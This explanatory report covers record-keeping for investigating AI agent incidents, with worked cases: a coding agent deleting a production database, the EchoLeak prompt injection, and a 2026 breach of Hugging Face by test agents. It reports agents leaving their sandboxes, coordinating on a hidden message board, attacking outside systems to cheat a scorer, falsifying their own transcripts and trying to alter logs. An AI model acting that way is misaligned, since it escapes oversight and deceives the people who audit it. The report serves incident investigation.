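# Record integrity standards for investigating frontier AI incidents

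## What an investigator needs from the records of an AI incident

Record integrity standards are rules for making and keeping records so that someone who was not present can later rely on them. Drug manufacturers have worked under such rules for decades, but AI developers have nothing as settled. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, reports that no standard yet exists for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out tasks by acting on other software as well as answering questions.

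An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its limits in a way that could have caused harm. (The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks such events, uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a near miss a "hazard".) In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When a simpler system goes wrong, an investigator may need only one input and one output. But an agent takes a long series of steps, each dependent on the ones before, and the investigator may not be able to understand the step that did the damage without seeing a file the agent opened twenty minutes earlier.

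### A deleted database

Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its code. A nightly job keeps failing, and an engineer asks the agent to clear out some old test data. The agent searches the company's files and finds a password for the database server. At 14:03:07 UTC, it sends a command that deletes the customer database, which nobody had asked it to do.

The agent runs on a language model. The model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one moment. The provider can change the weights behind a product name without notice, so recording the name does not establish which checkpoint was running at 14:03:07.

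A model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness, which many researchers call "scaffolding", is the software that gives the model its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The prompt includes the engineer's request, the system prompt (standing instructions that the engineer may never see) and the contents of any files the agent has opened. A tool call is the model's request to do something other than produce text. For example, the model writes the delete command, and the harness sends it to the server. The model may also write a chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. The transcript is the stored sequence of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results.

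A transcript can be complete and accurate and still not show what happened to the database. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The coding agent might likewise end by reporting that the test data is gone. The investigator has to check the database server to learn what the command removed.

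A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the company computes the hash of the transcript at 14:10 and gets the same value in October, the file has not changed in between, though it may already have been wrong at 14:10.

### What has to be known

To explain the deletion, an investigator has to establish seven things.

| What must be known | What would show it in the database case |
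|---|---|
| Which model, with which settings | The checkpoint's hash, the harness version, and settings such as temperature, which governs how much chance enters into the model's choice of words |
| What it was told | The engineer's request and the system prompt, word for word |
| What it read | Every file, web page and stored memory that the harness put in front of the model, as it stood that afternoon |
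| What it reasoned | The chain of thought that preceded the command |
| What it did | The exact tool call, its time, and the password or account behind it |
| What changed in the world | The database server's own log, and the state of the backups |
| Who could have stopped it | Permissions, approval settings, alerts, and the people who received them |

No single party is likely to hold all of these records. The company has the harness and its logs, the developer has the weights, and the hosting firm has the server. The records also disappear at very different speeds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence from the most to the least short-lived. The contents of the processors' memory come first, since the next request may overwrite them. Next is the assembled context window, the full text the model was given when it acted,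 which usually disappears with the request unless the harness has been set up to log it. Weights and training data last longest, but the developer holds them, so the party that first suffers the harm often can't reach the evidence that best explains the cause. In the database case, the third row of the table is the most urgent, because the text that misled the agent may already be gone if the company starts collecting evidence at 14:30, even if the developer still has the weights.

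The last row is the easiest to overlook. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy a system's design allows from the autonomy the agent had at the time. The company's policy may require a human to approve every destructive command, but the engineer may have switched approvals off that morning. An investigator who has only the policy would look for a fault in the approval software. Pustozerova and colleagues also want a record of whose identity the agent used for each tool call, because an agent that uses the engineer's permissions points to a different failure from an agent that has too many permissions of its own.

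A real case from 2026 resembled the invented one. On April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made a single call to the hosting company Railway that deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* carried the founder's account, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's. The agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the customer's whole account, and Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any script. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The route the agent used had no such delay, though Railway has since added one.

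That is a good account of what the agent did and what might have stopped it, but it gives little explanation of why the agent did it. A hosting company receives only the request and can't see the prompt or files behind it. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent later "confessed" to having guessed and skipped verification. But a model's answer to a question asked after the event is new text. It may be correct, but it is not a record of what the model wrote or computed before the call.

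Public accounts differ even on the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports in a short summary labelled as AI-generated that the agent deleted all the backups and caused significant data loss. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, that Railway kept separate copies offsite, and that the customer got all its data back. The two accounts may date from different days, but a reader who has only the monitor's entry cannot tell whether they do.

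### Telling one cause from another

A list of facts is only useful if it helps an investigator tell one explanation from another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the most developed attempt to connect facts to explanations. It borrows from aviation and other fields that trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices down to one person's slip, and it sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

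System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and harness. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the flattery in combination. An outsider would have needed a log of those changes to form this hypothesis.

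Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with excessive permissions, or a web page containing hostile instructions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a person's orders and gives sound advice. On busy days the order system rejects some of its requests, and the agent, though unchanged, falls back on generic answers.

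Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm. In a cognitive error, the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a bad choice, or carries out a good choice wrongly. The term is meant to describe flaws in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

In the database case, all three kinds of cause are possible. The harness may lack a check on destructive commands (system). An out-of-date file may have described the customer database as test data (contextual). Or the agent may have misread an accurate file (cognitive). The deletion looks the same from outside in each case, but the repairs have little in common, and correcting the file would not fix a fault in the harness. The paper acknowledges that the groups overlap, since several causes can hold at once, and presents the sorting as a guide to possible repairs.

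Ezell and colleagues then match each group to the records that could test it. They ask for activity logs (the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness), system documentation (versions, settings, change logs and, in serious cases, access to the model itself), and information about the tools. Most items on their list bear on only one group. Investigators can use user prompts, outside information and details of the tools to test for contextual causes, and the logs of the harness's components to test for system causes. Cognitive errors are harder to investigate because, apart from settings and model access, which serve mainly to re-run the event, the only records that bear on them are the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. Investigators therefore have the narrowest range of evidence on what the agent was "thinking", which is what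 people most want to know after a deletion.

The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and documents. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot's model followed them and disclosed confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe it. The advisories show that the email carried a malicious request and that Copilot's harness neither caught the input nor stopped the output. They don't explain how the filters worked or what kinds of wording would succeed. They also leave the cognitive cause unclear. Copilot's model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To decide between these explanations, an investigator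 would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning, none of which is public. To judge whether the fix was adequate, they would also need Microsoft's change logs, which aren't public either.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes activity logs that range from summaries, samples or only actions above some threshold of significance to a record of everything the agent did. Fuller logs cost more to store and analyse and expose more of the user's private life. The paper also points out that two parties can log the same tool call. The firm that runs the agent can see how the tool's answer affected what the agent did next, and the tool's provider can see what the call did to the tool. In the database case, the tool provider's log is also useful because the agent's side did not write it.

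Pustozerova and colleagues, writing two years later, think the earlier lists leave out too much for incidents involving an attacker. They add a record of every read from and write to the agent's memory, since someone may have planted a false note there weeks before. They also add the chain of delegation, because the agent that sent the command may have been following another agent's instructions, and the messages between agents, because the combination can fail even when each component works as designed. They call their list preliminary and leave open which items should be compulsory.

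### Whether the record can be trusted

Even if the company hands over a transcript that seems to cover all of this, the investigator still has to check whether it is complete, whether it is authentic, and whether the order of its events is known. A transcript is authentic if it comes from the stated system and time and nobody has altered it since. Regulated industries say that records have data integrity if they are complete, accurate and trustworthy from creation to disposal.

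Completeness is the hardest of these to establish, because a transcript with forty tool calls looks the same whether the agent made forty or forty-one. Some gaps are innocent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the firm deploying an agent may be unable to monitor the context that users supply, and that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing. Other gaps may be deliberate. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised agent can manipulate its own logs, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme can design an attack that falls outside it. They call the completeness of incident reports an open research question. Investigators can partly check for gaps by comparing the transcript with other records. If the database server logged a command at 14:02:51 that the transcript lacks, the transcript is incomplete. Agreement between the two gives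 some reassurance, but only about actions that reached the server. Even a complete log can be useless if it shows that a web agent clicked at a certain point on the screen but not that the button there was marked "approve".

To authenticate a record, an investigator must establish that the file is unchanged and that the recorded behaviour came from a particular model. A hash helps only with the first. It can show that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, provided that whoever might alter the file could not also replace the hash. For the second, Dehghantanha and Homayoun say, investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed action and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. They list this among the field's unsolved problems. In their worked example, a regulator saves the transcripts and the version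 label that the system reported, and later learns that the provider has since updated the model. The regulator can still test the updated model, but can only assume that it resembles the one involved in the incident.

An investigator needs to know the order of events because responsibility can depend on it. Suppose an engineer's laptop logged a click on "approve" at 14:03:09 and a server logged an AI agent's deletion at 14:03:07. The agent appears to have acted before the engineer approved. But if the laptop's clock was three seconds fast, the click came at 14:03:06, and a human authorised the deletion. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the ordinary difficulties of systems that run on several machines. A log that numbers each command and repeats that number in the approval would settle the question without relying on clocks.

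### What a chain of thought is evidence of

A chain of thought can pass all three tests and still mislead, because the text may not reflect the process that led to the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers debug the wrong fault. The paper argues that a chain of thought counts as an explanation only if its steps causally influenced the conclusion, and that it is not enough for them to be correct or plausible.

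Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in text before answering, acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. Those models are now old, and planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to similar problems without any planted cue. For example, models answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasoning to support each answer. In the paper's own experiments, some chains of thought stated nothing false but left out an important part of the decision. Such omissions are probably worse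 for an investigator than contradictions, because contradictions are visible in the record.

The reasoning still has some value as evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat on a test by skipping the checks on its code. They also cite the finding that training a model not to write such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour, so the weight of a chain of thought depends partly on how the developer trained the model. It therefore seems right to keep the reasoning and treat it as a lead. If the coding agent wrote at 14:03:02 that it was looking at the test server, the next step is to check whether anything it had read showed this.

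The published lists of what to record overlap a good deal, but people disagree much more about how to get such records and how far to trust them. Some would impose strict record rules on AI developers, modeled on the drug industry's rules and its ALCOA+ criteria for a good record. Others want logs built so that any later alteration can be detected, whoever made it. A third group focuses on the people whose prompts and files fill these logs, and would prefer that firms keep less and delete it sooner. A fourth would keep the practice voluntary and let each developer decide what to save and what to show to outsiders.

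## What the records showed after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. But the sandboxes shared a server, Artifactory, that supplied software packages, and agents found they could use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

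*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

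On July 9, agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next day, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose its secrets, and within twelve hours agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production machines. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

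### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had concluded that an autonomous agent system carried out the entire attack, but it did not know which model the agents ran on. It thought the attacker might have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

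On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity around Artifactory, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI states that nothing then tied the alert to Hugging Face. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to its breach. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

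According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realised there was only one incident when it learned about the cancelled credentials. OpenAI went public on July 21. A day earlier, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could attribute the attack only to an unnamed agent framework. The identification therefore depended on both companies keeping track of the same stolen credentials and on one contacting the other.

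OpenAI also had earlier evidence of the behaviour. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July.

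### What Hugging Face could rebuild

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 44% of the actions fell on July 11.

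Most of the detail came from the Modal sandbox, a machine that belonged to neither company. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting off the intrusion, and could reconstruct the commands the agents had run. It then matched those commands to its own platform logs, including logs from the machines that process datasets. The platform logs alone would have shown only what happened when a request arrived. With the sandbox logs, Hugging Face could also see what the agent had sent in many of its tool calls.

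The logs were hard to read because the agents had cut up, compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest after it worked out the encryption key. The company first tried to analyse the material with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. In a passage that Willison quotes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face lists "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI agents have increased.

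Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions, but it had only some of the sandbox's logs, so nobody can tell from this figure what share of the attack it covers.

The recovered actions were also weak evidence of who was acting and why. The summary that Schneier quotes refers throughout to "the agent", although hundreds took part. Hugging Face reasonably inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, since agents did take datasets that appeared to hold them. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' chains of thought, had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly wanting to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The actions alone would hardly have suggested that agents wanted to fool the scorer,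 though the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its source code, and that its published packages matched their expected hashes. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository on July 13 and opened a draft request to merge the change, which triggered an automated workflow. The request was not merged, and the branch no longer exists. The two reports are compatible if the review described the code as it stood after the branch was gone. Matching hashes are good evidence that the published software is intact, but they can't reveal a change made elsewhere and then removed.

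The agents had stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 of these files. HiddenLayer points out that both companies' accounts are reconstructions from whatever their logging systems retained. The public files allow a partial check on those accounts that does not depend on what either company chose to release.

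### The transcripts and the message board

Learning what the agents had read and thought required examining OpenAI's records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. The terms of the visit allowed OpenAI to redact their report. Their evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and they used AI agents for most of the reading.

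OpenAI made the copy of the board on July 20. The relevant part of Artifactory contained about 20 million files and folders, and the researchers worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz", the prefix that agents put on their messages. Most of these entries were fragments, because agents had to split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once grouped, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. Some further items that were harder to classify bring the total to more than 70,000. Nearly a quarter of the files were incomplete or corrupt.

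The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, and many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion's known steps. The researchers took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the board and looked for their authors in this set, but found them for only three. OpenAI repeated this check with about 300 such messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

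OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. It selected them by a much simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym run by the two models between July 7 and July 13 that contained the board's address and the "zz" prefix. An outsider can judge what such a rule will miss. A search for known steps of an intrusion tends to return what the searcher already knows. Wijk and colleagues learned only on the third visit, with the larger set, that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts.

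### How much was missing

The board and the transcripts recorded many of the same acts separately, so the researchers could use one to test the other. If the transcripts were complete, one of them should show the author of each board message posting it. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from July 7 to July 13 and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

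The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only an agent that had probably written the message or a script that had sent it, and for one it found no author. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, chance alone would allow the true share captured to be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

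Some of the missing activity was lost in resets. An agent's commands ran inside a container, a self-contained software environment that occasionally returned to an earlier state. Each reset also returned the agent's memory to that state and deleted the latest part of the transcript, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Resets erased the records of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board, according to a separate calculation.

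Other transcripts are missing their endings. In three cases, a message appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after its apparent author's transcript ended. The researchers do not know how many transcripts have this defect. They also can't explain why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Their searches found less than they expected about how agents finally submitted their answers, and they attribute this partly to the sudden stop and partly to the missing endings.

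The 90% figure covers activity on one message board. Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. The researchers found this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely. An agent that joined the attack without using the board would probably be missing from the transcripts, and the test could not have detected this.

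The test also could not detect a message that someone had deleted from the board before OpenAI copied it. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by July 13, and by July 19 they controlled the cluster of machines it ran on. Editing or deleting messages would then have been fairly easy. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to do this up to July 13, but none that succeeded, and they saw little reason for agents to want to. They consider a significant alteration unlikely but cannot rule it out, because they had no transcripts from the following week. In the first hours of July 20, the day OpenAI copied the board, its staff also disabled 311 repositories on the server and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The researchers don't give the hour of the copy, so it is unclear whether it came before or after these changes.

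### Restoring the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. Agents occasionally learned the real time, for example by checking their computer's clock. The researchers used these moments as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw 12:00 and then, ten entries later, 12:10, the method would put the fifth entry at 12:05, even if the second entry alone had taken eight minutes.

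The researchers tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test barely covers the long stretches without any. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, half at known times and half in between. The known times were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. Where known times are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript, the error may still be hours, and the largest in the trials was about nine hours. OpenAI was able to provide all 20 exact times, so its systems held at least some that the transcripts lacked.

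Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for the main sequence of events. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41. The researchers put the first command on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on July 11, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. The accounts differ on the number of credentials, with the researchers reporting two working ones and OpenAI reporting 14. The two sets of times are not fully independent, since the researchers used OpenAI's data and took some technical details from the companies' timelines.

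Timing errors matter more when the question is which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose technique spread across the board, but the researchers say wrong timestamps may have created that impression. Another falsification appeared to predate the board itself. The researchers suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or no falsification took place.

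Hugging Face and OpenAI differ by hours on when commands first ran with full control of the Modal sandbox. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows this happening from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI says code first ran there at 08:30 and dates the first confirmed full control to 11:34. OpenAI may have listed the earliest events it could confirm from its own side. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself, so its earlier time seems more likely to be right, unless the sandbox's clock was wrong.

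OpenAI and the researchers also give different start times for the message board, probably because they define its start differently. OpenAI dates the first post to 16:01 on July 8, while the researchers date the board from about 23:00. The researchers also report that the board's founder had discovered how to create folders there seven hours before it posted a real message, so OpenAI may have counted the first folder as the first post.

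### Entries that were false when written

At least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%, contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript does not accurately show what the agent ran or what came back. In one example, the recorded command should have printed one word, but the recorded result is a different word. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise.

The agents believed that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they wanted it to find none. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The researchers found only a few weak signs that agents were trying to deceive humans.

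There may be more falsified entries than the 96 transcripts suggest. The automated search missed some cases that the researchers knew about from other evidence, and a skilful forgery would be hard to find. The researchers argue that agents would not have gone straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, so a large hidden forgery should have left some half-successful attempts, and they saw none. That argument is fair for the period up to July 13 but weaker for the following week, when agents gained far more control over OpenAI's systems. The researchers had no transcripts from that week.

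Agents also tried to erase things that their transcripts already contained. According to Redwood Research's summary, they altered some logs within their reach, but a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts without using those logs. Many agents realised this and tried anyway. The researchers found no case in which an agent changed a transcript entry after the fact.

The separate mechanism did not protect against a false result, because it stored whatever it received. A hash would not have helped either, since the entry was already false when it was stored. An investigator needs a record from the system that received the tool call to expose the false result.

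OpenAI's report appears to contradict this finding. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, who published on the same day, write that agents altered outputs in the transcripts the researchers received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had rewritten a stored entry. Neither report explains the difference. On the transcripts, the researchers' finding is better supported because they give specific examples.

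### The messages from before July 6

Agents had been leaving messages on Artifactory since May. On June 26, some of them gained administrator access to the server, and on July 4 their traffic brought it down. The two reports seem to disagree about what happened to the server's contents. OpenAI states that on July 5 it took the compromised server offline and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI switched to a fresh server on July 6. OpenAI told them that the switch wiped the cache and erased all the messages on the board.

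The agents would have lost their board even if OpenAI kept the old server's storage as evidence, because a fresh server starts empty. OpenAI's report supports this explanation, since it lists dated posts from before the replacement and quotes one from May 12 in which an agent asks others to upload a file. But OpenAI could have taken those details from transcripts or network logs, so they do not prove that the preserved storage holds the whole board. The storage also may not have been intact when OpenAI preserved it, because agents had administrator access for more than a week before July 5.

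The outside researchers saw one transcript from before July 6 and no board activity from the ten days before that date. If OpenAI kept other records from before July 6, the researchers did not see them. They had only OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

The gap limits what investigators could learn about the cause. According to OpenAI, the research model was in training while agents were using the earlier board, and training sometimes reinforced the use of such improvised channels. A tendency learned this way would be what Ezell and colleagues call a system factor, a property the agents already had when the July test began. Records from July can show agents using a message board extensively, but not where they learned to do it. The agreed scope of the outside investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

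### Which agent did what

Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of the identity behind each tool call. That record would have been of limited use at OpenAI, where many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. The credential could show that one of these workloads had acted, but not which one. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6. Agents chose their own names on the board they set up afterwards, and anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered something it had not meant to.

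Some agents responded by signing their messages. A digital signature lets a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of July 13, nineteen agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. However, nothing tied a key to a particular run. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident when the larger set of transcripts let them trace nearly any message to its writer.

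Hugging Face was in a worse position, because the agents were using other people's identities. One agent found credentials belonging to real users and posted them on the board for the others. Much of the attack came through the Modal sandbox, which belonged to an unrelated customer. noze adds that the agents later obtained a signing key that let them issue valid credentials themselves. To Hugging Face, requests made in these ways could look like legitimate activity by a user or an internal service.

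OpenAI could still attribute some actions to one model or the other. For example, it reports that a GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face server credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. OpenAI could not have identified the model from the credential, since every agent on the board had access to it. But because the agents passed credentials around and stored them in a common place, OpenAI also had the files that led it to Hugging Face on July 20.

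## The case for adopting the record rules of drug manufacturing

Most of what outsiders know about the July breach comes from records that OpenAI and Hugging Face kept and chose to share. Drug regulators have worked from manufacturers' own records for decades, and their rules for those records are the closest existing template for AI.

Measuring what a tablet contains destroys it, so drug manufacturers test a sample and sell the rest. If one tablet in 5,000 is contaminated, a random sample of 30 will contain no contaminated tablets about 99.4% of the time. Regulators therefore also check how the firm made the batch, and they depend largely on the firm's records to do so. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces rules called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) states that a drug is legally "adulterated"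 if the methods or controls used to make it fall short of those rules. The agency can therefore act over unreliable records without first showing that any tablet is defective.

Outsiders are in a similar position with an AI agent. An agent that deletes a database once in 5,000 runs will probably pass any test of ordinary length, and once it has deleted one, nobody can tell why from the empty server. Whoever holds the best evidence may also be embarrassed by it, as with a drug company that has made a bad batch. The records also serve much the same purpose. The FDA defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that "allows for reconstruction of the course of events" in which someone created, changed or deleted a record.

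### What the rules require

Part 211 of the US drug regulations specifies which records a manufacturer must make. Under *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations), every batch needs its own record, with complete information on how the firm produced and controlled it. Laboratory records must contain complete data from all the tests needed to show that a product meets its specifications, so a firm can't keep the passing results and throw away the rest. Under FindLaw's *§ 21.211.194 Laboratory records*, a laboratory that changes a test method must record its reason and show that the new method is at least as accurate. The laboratory must also record every calibration of its instruments and recording devices. For an AI developer, the equivalent would include regular checks of each machine's clock, which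 would reveal that the engineer's laptop was three seconds fast when it logged the click on "approve".

For computerised records, § 211.68 requires backups to be exact, complete and secure from alteration or loss, and allows only authorised staff to change the records. eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements* requires manufacturers to keep records for at least one year after the batch expires, so they must keep those for a tablet with a three-year shelf life for at least four years. A model has no expiry date, but a regulator could start the retention period on the day the developer withdraws the checkpoint.

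The duty to investigate may be the most useful of these rules for AI. Section 211.192 (govinfo, 2019) requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch never left the factory. The firm must also investigate other batches the fault may have affected, and record its conclusions and follow-up. Under such a rule, the OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run on June 27 would have had to check whether agents in other runs were also using the message board, and write up what they found. Their leaders might then have learned of the board before the attack.

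Part 11 governs how firms must handle electronic records that other rules require. Its audit trail clause has not changed since 1997, although the FDA has added exemptions elsewhere in the part, mainly for food records (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). The system must independently record the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, so if a technician corrects a result from 94 to 98, a reviewer must still be able to see the 94. The firm must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record. Because Part 11 does not specify which records a firm must make, an AI regulator who copied only this part would get well-protected logs but leave each developer to choose what to log.

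The FDA lists its 2018 guidance as final. The guidance explains how the agency interprets these regulations but is not binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a recommendation. Inspectors elsewhere have a similar document from PIC/S, a cooperation scheme among more than 50 drug inspection authorities. It began as a 41-page draft, *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2016), and the final version, PI 041-1, took effect in July 2021.

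The European Union is revising its record rules for drug manufacturing. Under the European Commission's current *Annex 11* (2011), on computerised systems, firms need only consider an audit trail "based on a risk assessment". According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, the proposed replacement would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data. Firms would have to keep the trails locked on, and the system would log any attempt to disable them. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* includes this draft, a new Annex 22, on AI, and a revised Chapter 4, on documentation, which would cover images, video and audio as well as text. A similar rule for AI would help investigators of incidents involving web agents, whose logs may show where they clicked but not the label on the button.

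None of the three drafts is final. The consultation closed in October 2025, and Annex 22 is expected to be published in early 2027, according to June 2026 minutes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* described all three as works in progress on November 25, 2026.

### ALCOA+ and the deleted database

Histories usually credit the acronym ALCOA to Stan Woollen, an FDA official who used it as a memory aid in the early 1990s. It stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. In a 2010 paper on electronic data from clinical trials, European regulators added complete, consistent, enduring and available, and the longer list became known as ALCOA+. The table applies ALCOA+ to the coding agent that deleted a customer database.

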